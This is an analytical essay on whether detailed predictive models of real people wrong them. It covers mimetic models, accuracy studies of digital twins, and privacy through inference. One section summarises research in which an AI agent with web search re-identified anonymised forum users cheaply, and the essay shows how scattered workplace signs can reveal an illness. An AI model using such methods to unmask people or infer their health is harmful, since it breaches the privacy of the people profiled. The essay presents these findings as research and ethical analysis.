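# Do Detailed Predictive Models of Real People Wrong Them?

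## What these models are and what it means to wrong someone

A person-specific model is software built from one individual's data to predict or reproduce what that individual would do in new situations. Chess players can practise against an engine fitted to one opponent's past games. Office workers can feed a former colleague's messages to an open-source tool and get an AI agent that works and talks somewhat as the colleague did. *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* (Hou, 2026) describes a Peking University student who built a model of his father, who died in 2021, from his father's messages and voice recordings.

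Detailed predictive models of real people raise familiar worries about fraud and leaked data. They also raise the moral question of whether building, keeping or using a model of someone wrongs that person even if nobody is deceived, no data leaks and the model itself feels nothing. To answer this, we need a fairly exact idea of what counts as such a model and of what it means to wrong someone, which people often confuse with harming them.

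### What counts as a person-specific model

The best definition to start from is in *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022), which describes a mimetic model as an algorithm trained on one specific individual's data and designed to predict and simulate how that person would behave in situations the data do not contain. It imitates one individual, whereas most human-like software imitates people in general. It is generative, producing new behaviour instead of replaying old behaviour. It is also interactive, so its output depends on what another person or the surrounding environment has just done. A system that could write new emails in your style, even to someone you have never met, is therefore a mimetic model of you, while a single forged email is not.

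McIlroy-Young and colleagues also distinguish four roles. The target is the real person whom the model describes. The creator builds the model, the operator runs it, and the interactor talks to it, competes against it or only watches its output. Suppose an online course offers its students a model of one of its human teaching assistants. The assistant is the target, the students are interactors, and the course staff may be both creator and operator.

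One person can fill several roles. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) imagines a designer, Maya, who acquires a product that models her from her emails, meeting transcripts and past decisions. She lets it draft replies and attend minor meetings, so she is both its target and its operator. As McIlroy-Young and colleagues point out, privacy and consent are less of a concern in cases like hers. It matters more what she should disclose to the people who receive the model's replies or meet with it. When the target is neither creator nor operator, the target's own complaint becomes the main concern.

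Fidelity is how closely the model's output matches what the target would do. It comes in degrees, and a model with little of it is a caricature, but it can still be a person-specific model. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the office tool turns chat logs, emails and documents into a package of instructions for a general AI agent, with one part on how the colleague works and another on how the colleague communicates. By 28 May 2026 the project's public gallery listed 215 packages. The developers deny that these are faithful simulations of anyone, or "consent proxies". Their denial of faithfulness concerns how good the likeness is, not whether the package models a particular person. The tool accepts corrections such as "he would not say that", which make sense only if the package is meant to match what he would say, so it is a person-specific model, though possibly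 a poor one.

Recommendation profiles, deepfakes and biographies resemble these models but lack at least one of the three features. A recommendation profile predicts one person's behavior, but only on a narrow matter, such as which film they will pick next, and the service uses the predictions to choose what to show them, not to act in their place. A deepfake shows a real person doing something they never did, but its maker normally fixes the whole performance in advance, and it cannot respond to questions. A biography may explain its subject better than any software could, but its text is fixed, so a reader who wonders how the subject would have handled a new quarrel has to extrapolate from it.

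That last difference is larger than it looks. McIlroy-Young and colleagues compare a chess player who studies an opponent's published games with one who plays against a model of the opponent. The first player has to work out from those games how the opponent would respond to an unfamiliar position. The second can rely on the model's generalisations, which are probably more accurate than a person's, and can make a move, see the reply, take the move back and try another. Whether this works better than traditional preparation was still an open empirical question when McIlroy-Young and colleagues wrote. They rightly treat most of these boundaries as matters of degree, since a deepfake that could hold a conversation would be a mimetic model.

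Bonagiri and colleagues have a slightly broader concern, which includes a model of "workers like Maya" when an employer applies it as though it revealed Maya's own mind. Such a model contains none of her data, so it is not person-specific in the sense above, but someone who treats her according to it may well wrong her too.

### Harm, wrong and rights violation

A harm is a setback to someone's interests, whether or not anyone did wrong. To wrong someone is to breach a duty owed to them, even if the breach leaves them no worse off.

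A person can be harmed without being wronged. When someone wins the final of a local chess tournament, they cause their opponent to go home without the prize money. But if the winner played by the rules, they did not wrong the loser, because they owed the loser nothing more. So showing that a model of someone leaves that person worse off is not enough to show that anybody wronged them.

Suppose a houseguest reads your diary, puts it back and never mentions it. You never find out, and the guest treats you just as before. Most people think the guest has still wronged you. A moral right to privacy may explain why, and Munch's *What We Owe Past Selves* suggests this explanation for reading a diary against its author's will.

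*Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis* (Healey 2017) rejects the view, which some people hold, that an act wrongs you only if it goes against some interest of yours. Its test case comes from the philosopher Arthur Ripstein. While you are out, a stranger lets himself into your home without damaging the lock and naps in your bed, wearing clean pyjamas and a hairnet. He leaves no trace. You are no worse off by any ordinary measure, yet he has plainly wronged you.

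David Owens, another philosopher, proposes that the interest at stake is an interest in the very fact that such an act wrongs you unless you consent to it. Healey objects that this only restates what needed explaining, because nobody has shown how your life goes better just because the act counts as a wrong. A more natural reply is that you have an interest in controlling what happens to your home or your diary, and that an intruder damages this interest even if you never learn of him. Healey has some sympathy with this reply but doubts that our confidence that the nap was a wrong depends on finding an interest it damaged. The alternative is to use interests to assess rules instead of individual acts. Because people have interests in privacy and autonomy, they can reasonably reject a rule that would let others use their beds at will. They are therefore entitled to expect others to stay out,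 and anyone who violates that expectation wrongs them, even when nothing is lost.

The appeal to control and Healey's alternative lead to the same verdict on the nap, but they differ in what someone who objects to a new practice has to show. Under the appeal to control, the objector has to name an interest that the particular act sets back. Under Healey's alternative, it is enough that people have good reason to refuse a general permission for acts of that kind, which is easier to show about a model that never affects its target's life.

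Rights violations are the most familiar wrongs. If a neighbour borrows your bicycle without asking, they violate your right to it. You could have demanded that they leave it alone, and you could have made the borrowing permissible by agreeing to it. Many writers hold that every wrong to a person violates a right. The legal philosopher Nicolas Cornell argued against this view in a 2025 book, and Molina, in *Wrongs and Rights Come Apart, by Nicolas Cornell*, lists Cornell's opponents, who range from the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone to several prominent living ethicists.

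Sandy Steel discusses one of Cornell's examples in a 2025 review for the legal journal Jotwell. A co-worker who dislikes a customer falsely tells him that the South Bridge has reopened, and you overhear. Later that day you have an asthma attack, head for the hospital by way of the bridge, and find it closed. Cornell argues that the co-worker has wronged you and owes you an apology but has violated no right of yours, since nobody could have foreseen that you would rely on the lie. Steel is not convinced, and suggests that everyone may have a right not to suffer serious distress through a lie, whether or not the distress was foreseeable. Steel also thinks it is less clear that you would have a legitimate grievance if the co-worker had merely been careless about the facts.

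This argument matters little for person-specific models, because their creators always have the target in mind, whereas the victims in examples like the bridge are people the wrongdoer could not have had in mind. We can discuss duties owed to the target without settling whether each duty is based on a right. But it does matter that the rights in dispute are moral ones. An employer who shows that no statute or contract entitled a former employee to object has not shown that the employee has no moral complaint.

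### A model that feels nothing

The rest of this report assumes that the model is not sentient, meaning that it has no experiences and nothing can go well or badly for it. Bonagiri and colleagues write that the ethical significance of a similar category they define "does not depend on sentience". They say it matters because clinicians, employers and platforms are ready to treat the output as evidence of what a real person thinks, wants or would accept. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI clones of personalities, also separates the ethics of target persons from the ethics of the clones, and assigns consent, impersonation and the protection of biographical data to the former.

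If a model could suffer, it would be a second possible victim, and its claims might conflict with the target's. For example, Ana might want a model of her deleted, while the model had an interest in continuing to exist. Deciding what people owe the model would not settle whether anyone had wronged Ana.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues ask what harm a real teaching assistant suffers if students verbally abuse a model of the assistant on a class forum. On the assumption that the model feels nothing, the abuse itself hurts nobody. Any harm must occur in the teaching assistant's own life, perhaps through a change in how the students regard the real person, and any wrong must involve someone failing to do what they owed the teaching assistant.

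### The case of Ana

Ana leaves her job after several years. Her manager still has lawful access to her work chats and emails, and uses them to build a model of her without asking her. Ana is the target, the manager is the creator and operator, and the interactor is whoever types to the model, sometimes a former colleague and sometimes the manager.

Hou reports a similar case at a gaming media company in China's Shandong province, where staff were writing to an AI double of a man who had resigned. It introduced itself as his digital avatar, answered routine questions, prepared presentations and sent calendar invitations, although a source at the company said it was not as smart as he was. The man had consented, but Chen Tianhao, a governance scholar at Tsinghua University, still placed the subject in a grey zone between labour, intellectual property and digital governance law. Ana, by contrast,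 did not consent. Bonagiri and colleagues call a model built without the person's knowledge or meaningful consent a "shadow twin". *Who are you?* (2026), a study of AI clones and personal message archives, ranks unauthorised impersonators as a more pressing concern than twins that people have agreed to.

The manager might now do any of several things:

- infer from Ana's late-night messages and cancelled meetings that she had been ill, and with what;
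- leave the model on a company drive and never open it;
- rehearse a dispute over Ana's unpaid bonus against the model, trying one offer after another until a low one succeeds;
- connect the model to the team chat, where it answers colleagues as Ana;
- settle what Ana's reference should mention by asking the model what she would want, without ringing her.

One of these acts could wrong Ana even if the others do not, because the possible complaint differs for each. The complaint about the inference is that the manager learns something about her, and it applies whether or not the manager uses that knowledge. Nobody has learned anything from the unopened model, so if it wrongs Ana, it does so without ordinary harm, like the nap. A sceptic will add that any manager who worked with her for years already has a rough mental model of her. Bonagiri and colleagues seem to support both sides on whether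 an unopened model can wrong someone. They locate the critical event at the moment somebody trusts a model's claim about a person, which would imply that the unopened model does not wrong Ana, but they also object to creating a usable representation outside the person's control.

The bonus dispute has the opposite difficulty. The harm is easy to find, since Ana may lose money, but hard bargaining is often fair, so we need to ask what rehearsing on a model of her changes. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest that it lets one side avoid a risk that both would normally share, because learning how to handle someone usually means exposing something of yourself. When the model answers colleagues, it involves other people as well as Ana's reputation and the value of her work. In the reference case, the wording might be exactly what Ana would have chosen, and she could still object that nobody asked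 her.

Higher fidelity also has different effects in the three cases. It makes the rehearsal more dangerous to Ana, since the manager learns more about where she will give way. In the team chat, it should mean fewer false statements in her name, though McIlroy-Young and colleagues warn that people are more likely to believe the mistakes of a model they have found accurate. For the reference, high fidelity is the manager's best defence.

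## How a model of one person is built and how well it predicts

A manager who wanted a model of Ana could start with an existing large language model, as most builders of person-specific models now do. A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text and already predicts fairly well how people in general talk and answer questions. The builder then adds information specific to Ana. Researchers often call the result a digital twin, or a twin. They test it by withholding some of a real person's answers from the model and checking whether it can reproduce them.

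A model may score well on such a test because of the data it has on Ana, or because Ana mostly answers as other people do. A single accuracy figure does not show how much each contributes.

### From data to a working model

Long interviews are one source of data. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on current issues. The transcripts average about 6,500 words. Surveys give more structured data. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about personality, reasoning ability, attitudes to money and reactions to classic psychology experiments. Several later studies reuse their dataset.

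Both teams recruited and paid people for the purpose. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) used existing records instead. They drew 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run since 1984, and used up to 766 of each person's answers on topics such as work, health, housing and income. They chose the panel because it resembles the customer data companies already hold in loyalty schemes and sales databases. Messages and social media posts are messier, since people rarely write them to describe themselves. The colleague.skill project uses this kind of material, and Ana's manager would too.

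The simplest way to get the data into the language model is to paste all of it into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers, with an instruction to answer as the person would. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a large test that builds on the Twin-2K-500 data, did this with about 128,000 characters of survey answers per person.

The format of the data also affects accuracy. Kinzinger and Hartmann compared a raw list of questions and answers with a prose summary of the same material. One participant had chosen the lowest of six points, "does not apply at all", for a statement about getting annoyed when others take her attention away. The summary included only that she does not react annoyed, not how strongly she had rejected the statement. When they supplied all the data, the raw list gave higher accuracy with every language model they tried.

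With retrieval, software searches the target's records for passages that bear on the question and puts only those into the prompt. This suits archives too large to paste in whole, such as years of email. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) describes a related but more elaborate method for predicting whether people would buy a product at a given price. The system proposed traits that might matter, looked up each person's answers on those traits, and kept a trait only if it improved predictions for a small group of test cases. It kept two traits, restraint in spending and a taste for distinctive brands. Together they drew on seven survey answers per person, which produced better predictions than the full survey history.

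Fine-tuning changes a language model's internal settings by training it further on new examples. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the same questions it would be tested on. The model could thus learn which answers tend to go with which kinds of life story before it had to predict a new person's answers. A builder with enough data on one person can also fine-tune a model on that person alone, which is how models of individual chess players are built.

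After collecting the data, the builder asks the model new questions. Researchers have to make sure the questions really are new, so Park and colleagues removed those that substantively overlapped with the interview. Even so, they found that the interviews contained the answers to about one in ten of the scored questions, usually mentioned in passing under another topic. For about four in ten more, the interview gave the model some basis for an inference. For instance, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. For the remaining half, the model presumably had to rely mostly on its general knowledge of people.

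The last step is to score the answers. Strict scoring counts only exact matches, while lenient scoring gives partial credit for near misses. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 is off by one step out of a possible six, so it scores 0.83. Very low scores are unlikely under lenient scoring, and a twin with little predictive skill can still get a score that looks respectable.

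### User models in AI assistants

AI assistants also collect information about their users as a by-product of helping them. An assistant with memory keeps short notes of things the user asked it to remember and details the software selected as useful. It may also search earlier conversations or condense them into a running summary. When the user starts a new conversation, the service adds the relevant notes to the prompt, as a researcher would add survey answers. OpenAI gave ChatGPT saved memories in 2024 and extended its memory to past conversations in April 2025. Anthropic added memory to Claude later that year, with a summary that users can read and edit.

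Such a user model can include things the user never stated. Somebody who asks for gluten-free recipes one week and packed-lunch ideas the next may have a child with coeliac disease, and an assistant can record that guess or simply act on it. A twin is meant to answer as the user would, whereas an assistant uses its model to help answer the user's requests. But the same notes can serve as the data for a person-specific model if the assistant is instructed to predict what the user would say. None of the studies discussed here scored an assistant's user model against its user, so they don't show how accurate those predictions would be.

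### Two measures of accuracy

People don't always give the same answer when asked the same question twice. Toubia and colleagues repeated 88 of their questions about two weeks later, and by their lenient scoring, participants' new answers matched their old ones at a rate of 81.72%. It seems unfair to expect a model to predict someone better than that person's own earlier answers do, so researchers often report normalised accuracy, which is the model's agreement with the person divided by the person's agreement with themselves on the retest. The twins in *Twin-2K-500* reached 71.72%, which gives a normalised accuracy of about 88%.

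The twin's normalised accuracy is nearly nine-tenths partly because even random answers score high on this measure. Toubia and colleagues report that answering at random scores 59.17% on the same questions, which gives a normalised accuracy of 72% when divided by the retest rate. The twin covers a little over half of the distance from 72% to 100%.

A language model can beat random answers without any data about the target, because most people like free things and dislike pain. The fairer comparison is with the population baseline, the accuracy a model reaches from general knowledge of people alone. Individual gain is how much the target's data raises accuracy above that baseline.

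A model can have high normalised accuracy and no individual gain. Suppose, for example, that 90% of people say they would hand in a lost wallet, and that people repeat their own answer 95% of the time. A program that answers yes for everybody agrees with 90% of them, so its normalised accuracy is 90 divided by 95, or about 95%. Its individual gain is zero, and it is wrong about every person who would keep the wallet.

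*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* compared digital twins with their human counterparts in 19 new studies. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that, across 164 outcomes, twins given a person's full survey history reached 74.8% accuracy, while twins given an empty profile reached 73.4%. More than 500 answers from each person therefore added 1.4 percentage points. Twins given only 14 demographic facts reached 74.6%, which was not significantly different from the result with the full history. Random answers scored 62.9%, so the language model achieved 10.5 points of the twins' 11.9-point advantage over chance without any information about the person.

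The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was also weak, at about 0.20. It measures whether people who score high on a given question have twins who also score high. It would be 1 if the twins' answers ranked everyone perfectly and 0 if they did not help distinguish one person from another.

Normalised accuracy is still useful because it suggests how often someone would go wrong by consulting the model, compared with relying on the person's earlier answers. But if a manager's model of Ana scores 88% with no individual gain, it is in effect a model of an average employee.

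### How large the gain can be

Park and colleagues report much better results. Their project dates from 2024, but the current version runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, a recent frontier model and the most capable one in any of these studies. They counted how often predictions exactly matched people's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. Always choosing the sample's most common answer was right 59.3% of the time. A model given only demographic facts did barely better, at 60.4%. With the interview it scored 69.4%, and with both the interview and survey answers it scored 72.8%. When people were retested, they matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. The best model therefore gained 13.5 points over the most common answer, about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency.

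When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, the model's accuracy fell only to 67.1%, so roughly 24 minutes of talk preserved most of the benefit. Accuracy also depended little on how people expressed themselves, since a bullet-point summary of the facts scored 68.7%.

*Identity from the Outside* cites older figures from the same project, which put normalised accuracy at 85% for models built from interviews and about 70% for models built from demographics. It concludes that interviews add roughly 15 points. Normalising the current averages in the same way gives 87% and 76%, which suggests an advantage closer to 11 points. The comparison is loose because the two versions may not score quite the same questions, but if anything the demographic models have improved more than the interview models.

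Kinzinger and Hartmann also found a substantial gain, with weaker language models. The licence for the German data ruled out closed commercial systems, so they used Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3, which are open-weight models that anyone can download. All three were small enough to run on one graphics processor and among the best of that size in May 2026. The baseline was measured with Qwen 3, which scored 65% to 66% on 183 held-back questions without any personal data. With all the personal data it scored 76.2%, a gain of 10.8 points. Their best result was 78.8%, from Gemma 4, though the same set-up reached 74.8% with only 38 basic facts about each person.

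| Study | Accuracy without the target's data | Accuracy with it | Retest | Normalised accuracy | Individual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, social survey | 59.3% | 72.8% | 79.5% | 92% | 13.5 points |
| Toubia and colleagues, experiments and prices | not reported | 71.7% | 81.7% | 88% | unknown |
| *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, 19 new studies | 73.4% | 74.8% | not reported | unknown | 1.4 points |
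| Kinzinger and Hartmann, German panel with Qwen 3 | 65–66% | 76.2% | not reported | unknown | 10.8 points |

The studies use different scoring rules, so the rows are not a ranking. But the difference between a gain of 1.4 points and a gain of more than ten still needs explaining. Kinzinger and Hartmann think that answers in the German panel carry more information about the individual than the personality and reasoning tests in *Twin-2K-500*. The kind of question probably matters too. Kinzinger and Hartmann chose their test questions at random from the same panel that supplied the data, so a model might predict one fact about someone's housing from several others. Park and colleagues suggest something similar when they describe using survey answers to predict survey answers as "predicting like". In the 19 new studies, the twins had to use a person's general traits to predict reactions to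 unfamiliar material.

Newer language models alone are unlikely to turn a general personality test into a good prediction of what someone does next. Toubia and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, which is now well out of date, for their main result. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) repeated the *Twin-2K-500* test with six other models, including the more recent DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4, which scored between 67.8% and 72.0%. Two older versions of DeepSeek V3 scored highest. None of the six is a current flagship, so the most advanced models might still do better.

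### Chess, where the record is nearly complete

Chess offers close to ideal conditions for modelling a person. Websites record every move and the exact position in which the player made it, and a keen player leaves thousands of games. The model has the same task the player had in those games, which is to choose a move in a new position.

Before their work on mimetic models, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and others built models of individual chess players. They started with Maia, a neural network trained on millions of online games to predict the move a human would make, which is often not the best one. To model a player, they trained it further on that player's games. The personal model predicted the player's moves more accurately than general Maia did. Because general Maia is a population baseline, this improvement is an individual gain as defined above.

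They also used the personal models to identify who had played a set of unnamed games. They checked which player's model predicted the moves best, and that player had usually played the games. This test is demanding because a model with no individual gain could not distinguish its target from other players, however high its normalised accuracy.

Still, the record of a player's chess games is complete only for the moves, so a model built from it has no data on how the player takes a defeat. Ana's record is incomplete even for the job she did, because her chats and emails leave out her phone calls, corridor conversations, and the messages she decided not to send.

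### What "high fidelity" can mean today

With rich data, a good model can now predict a person's answers about attitudes and life circumstances with accuracy fairly close to the person's own consistency when asked again. Personality is harder to predict. Park and colleagues' demographic model missed people's trait scores by an average of 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same error as giving everyone the average score. Interview and survey data reduced the error to 0.47, compared with an average difference of 0.30 when people retook the test themselves.

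The same data did not help predict choices with money at stake. Park and colleagues had participants play five economic games for real payments, deciding, for example, how much to share with or entrust to a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the combined model's predictions were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, while participants' own later choices differed from their earlier ones by only 0.21. The researchers suggest that interviews show how people understand themselves and what they say they value, but not how they act under particular incentives. If so, a manager should not rely much on a model to predict how Ana would bargain over her bonus.

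Shopping is only slightly more predictable. Deng and colleagues asked people for yes-or-no decisions on products at stated prices, where random guessing would be right half the time. With a person's entire survey history, the small model gpt-5.4-nano was right 57.3% of the time in one round of the survey. With the seven selected answers, it was right 62.3% of the time. Larger models given the full history were not consistently more accurate, although people repeated their own decisions 85% of the time, which left much stable behaviour to predict.

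Models' answers also tend to be more sensible than those of the people they represent. Toubia and colleagues described a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it, and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of their twins did. Zhang and Ma found refusal rates between 0.2% and 9.4% in the five newer or alternative models for which they give a figure.

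A model that answers email also needs to match the person's writing style. Zhang and Ma had twins write about memories of the pandemic and compared the texts with what the real people had written. Richer personal data brought the English texts closer to their targets in psychological content, such as how much they dwelt on threat or social ties, but not in surface features, such as how often they named specific people and places. These twins had only questionnaire answers to work from, so the result is weak evidence of how well a model would do with thousands of Ana's own messages, which show much better how she writes.

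Within each domain, accuracy also depends on the type of question, and twins can predict a group's average response while revealing little about how its members differ. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed 12 experiments from *Twin-2K-500* in which researchers had shown two groups different versions of a question. In one, people became more willing to take a risk when the wording stressed losses instead of gains. The twins showed the same effect at a similar size, but the correlation between twins and people within each group was 0.003, so the twins gave practically no information about who was more willing than others to take the risk. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028. This is a hard test, because the predictions came from GPT-4.1-mini and many of the tasks had no obvious connection with anything in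 the personal data. But a manager might well ask a question of the same form, such as "How would Ana react if we put it this way?"

Wang and Siu (2026), in *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, found the same split in a more practical setting. They interviewed office workers about how they work, built a model of each, and asked the models to judge ideas for new AI products. The models matched the overall spread of opinion but failed to reproduce the judgments of individual workers.

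Correlations can also overstate how well a twin predicts an individual. Zhang and Ma found that twins tracked the pattern of one person's answers across several questions fairly well, with medium to large correlations. When they held the question fixed and compared people, most correlations were below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were within the range expected by chance. A twin can score well on the first test by predicting that Ana, like nearly everyone, agrees more with "I try to be polite" than with "I enjoy being cruel."

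A population baseline helps least with unusual people, and personal data ought to matter most for them. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving language models the Facebook posts of 125 people and having the models fill in a 60-question personality test as each person would. The study then compared results for people with low, middling and high scores on each trait. For openness to new ideas and experiences, GPT-4 had an average error of 0.50 on a five-point scale, better than the 0.68 from drawing scores at random from a typical population. But the error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of people and about 1.1 for the least open quarter. The typical person in this sample was very open, so the model could do well on average by treating everyone as open.

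The models often gave answers that were too close to average for people with extreme traits. Two of them had a lower average error on openness, 0.47, when they saw no posts, and giving GPT-4 more of a person's text did not reliably help. Even when the researchers told the models a person's true trait scores, only GPT-4 turned them into convincing answers, mainly for extraversion and neuroticism.

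The exact errors are probably out of date. GPT-4 appeared in 2023, and the other models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, were small even for their time. The posts also came to less than a thousand words for a typical person, far less than a manager would have on Ana. But the pull towards the typical remains. With Claude Opus 5.5 and demographic data, the spread of Park and colleagues' simulated answers was only 70% of the real spread. Interviews and surveys raised that to 87%.

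Kinzinger and Hartmann sorted their questions by how well the language model did without personal data. Giving the model a person's full record instead of basic facts added 8.6 points on the hardest third of questions and only 2.2 on the easiest third, so rich data helped most where the common answer was a poor predictor. This shows that a model can learn someone's unusual answers, at least on the kind of factual and biographical question the panel asks, but not that it does equally well for people who are unusual in general.

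A model can also portray people as more consistent than they are. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites an analysis of the *Twin-2K-500* twins in which a few profile variables predicted the twins' answers better than they predicted the real people's. If Ana's messages show that she is cautious with budgets, a model may portray her as cautious about everything. A colleague who knew her might remember that she once quit a secure job to go sailing, but the model will lack that detail if it never came up at work.

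*Identity from the Outside* notes that the interview study compared recorded answers and did not test whether close friends or family would accept a model in conversation, or whether the model would stay accurate over the years. Zhang and Ma's work gives some reason to doubt that it would stay accurate. Telling their models the date of a survey and what was happening in the pandemic barely changed the predictions, even though the models could usually give the correct date when asked.

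These figures are all averages over many people, so the manager can't tell from them how good the model of Ana is. The manager could hold back some of her old emails and see whether the model predicts her replies, but that would mostly test it on routine business. To find out whether it predicts what she would want in her reference or what she would accept in a dispute, the manager would have to ask Ana.

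## Whether inferring private facts violates privacy

Suppose Ana was ill during her last year at the company and told nobody there. After she leaves, her manager asks the model about her health, something a manager would hardly ask an employee directly. The model draws on her late-night messages and cancelled meetings and names a likely illness. The manager had lawful access to every message, and nobody opened her medical records. If the manager has wronged her, the wrong lies in using her messages to infer a fact she never disclosed.

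Philosophers disagree about whether inferring private facts about someone can violate that person's right to privacy. Their arguments depend partly on how much anyone can learn this way.

### How harmless signs add up

Suppose that 2% of employees have a certain illness, and that 40% of those who have it often send messages after midnight, compared with 5% of those who don't. The habit is then eight times as common among the ill. But in a company of 100,000 people, 800 of the 2,000 ill employees often send late messages, and so do 4,900 of the 98,000 healthy ones. Only about 14% of these 5,700 people are ill. A manager who knows only that Ana often sends messages after midnight should therefore think she is very probably well.

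The probability that she is ill rises to 91% if she also cancelled a lot of meetings and asked how the company's sick pay works, assuming the signs are independent and each of these is again eight times more likely among the ill. Of the 800 ill people who send late messages, 40% also cancel meetings, which leaves 320, and 40% of those also ask about sick pay, which leaves 128. Only 5% of healthy people show each additional sign, so their number falls from 4,900 to 245 and then to about 12. About 140 people therefore show all three signs, and 128 of them are ill.

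Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result more quickly. The starting odds are 2 to 98, and each sign multiplies them by eight. Three signs bring the odds to about 10.4 to 1, or a probability of 91%.

None of the three facts is much of a secret, and Ana might have freely mentioned each to a different colleague. Someone can infer her illness only by combining them. This is the problem of aggregation, and a person-specific model makes it worse because it collects years of scattered remarks in one place, where anyone with access can search them.

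The calculation assumes that the signs are independent, meaning that showing one doesn't make another more likely, either among the ill or among the healthy. That is a strong assumption, because a new baby or a project with a team in another time zone could easily cause both late messages and cancelled meetings. If the three signs always came together, the second and third would add nothing, so the probability would stay at 14% and a manager who multiplied anyway would be far too confident.

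### What language models can work out

The strongest recent results concern identifying people from anonymised text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose identities were known because they had linked their accounts to LinkedIn. The researchers summarised each person's posts, removed names, links and account handles, and asked an AI agent with web search to identify the person. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. The researchers also tested 33 partly redacted interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published. As far as they could verify, the agent identified nine of the scientists correctly and two wrongly.

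In a larger test, Lermen and colleagues searched for the owners of LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When they set the system so that 99% of its matches were correct, it found 45.1% of the accounts. An older method that compares lists of facts such as cities and employers found 0.1%. The researchers also split the posts of Reddit users who discuss films into two sets and tried to match them up again. People were easier to link if they had mentioned more films in both sets. When 90% of its matches were correct, the system linked 3.1% of the people who had mentioned one such film and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

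The researchers acknowledge that these test subjects were probably easier to find than most, since people who link an account to their LinkedIn profile are not trying hard to hide. On the other hand, the larger tests used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, which newer models have since overtaken. Lermen and colleagues also point out that a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues. Following them up used to take hours of work and now costs a few dollars.

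The results are more mixed for cases like that of Ana's manager, who already knows who she is and wants to learn something about her. *SPARC* (2026) describes an earlier study in which researchers labelled 520 real Reddit profiles with eight personal attributes and showed that language models could infer such attributes without having memorised the text. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, found that even simple statistical classifiers often beat a naive guess at someone's gender, country of origin or personality type from their Reddit comments. This suggests that ordinary writing reveals more about its author than the author intended, although a naive guess is easy to beat.

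Mental health is closer to Ana's case. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which language models detected depression, stress or suicidal thoughts from text, and it concludes that users expose more than they explicitly disclose. But detecting signs of distress in a text is easier than knowing how a particular person is doing. In *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) tested the harder task with 80 adolescents from a study of depression and suicide risk. The adolescents donated their private Instagram messages and answered questionnaires about the past month, and ten language models predicted their answers from that month's messages.

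The models did best on matters that are visible in a conversation. Their predictions correlated at 0.38 with the teenagers' answers about how often they communicated about mental-health problems online, and at 0.31 with their answers about experiences of discrimination. For social support, belonging, disturbed sleep and two other measures, the correlations were between −0.23 and 0.06, so the predictions were practically no help in identifying who was worse off. Under lenient scoring, the predictions for belonging still appeared about 75% accurate, even though they fell in the right quarter of the scale less than a third of the time.

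Ding and colleagues attribute some of the failures to the evidence itself. A kind message shows that somebody offered support, but the recipient may not have felt supported. Messages sent at night show that someone was awake, but not that social media disturbs their sleep. Ana's late messages likewise don't establish anything about her health. The researchers used only models they could run themselves, to keep the data secure. A current flagship model with years of messages might do better. Still, a model could probably detect that Ana was away every second Tuesday more easily than it could determine whether she was depressed.

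People can do little to protect themselves from such inferences. *Beyond PII* (2025) mentions browser extensions that highlight personal details so users can remove them before messaging a chatbot, but the Hacker News agent worked from profiles that already lacked their most obvious identifiers.

### Three accounts of informational privacy

A person can lose privacy without anyone violating their right to it. If Ana tells a friend about her diagnosis, she has less privacy because one more person knows, but the friend has done nothing wrong. Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, accepts that inferences can reduce someone's privacy in this descriptive sense. The dispute is over when inferences violate the right to privacy, and the answer differs across the main accounts of what that right protects.

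On control accounts, privacy is the right to decide who learns personal things about you. The philosopher Andrei Marmor defends a version in which the right protects your interest in having reasonable control over how you present yourself to different people. Ana chose to appear healthy at work, and a correct inference about her health defeats that choice as thoroughly as a leaked medical file would. This supports her complaint, though how much control is reasonable is open to argument, since nobody can control everything that others infer from their behaviour.

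Strict control accounts also imply that you can lose privacy before anyone looks, an objection that Munch (2021), in *Don't Look*, credits to the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. If a neighbour buys a device that can X-ray your safe, you no longer control whether the neighbour sees what is inside. Yet most people would say your privacy is intact until the neighbour switches the device on.

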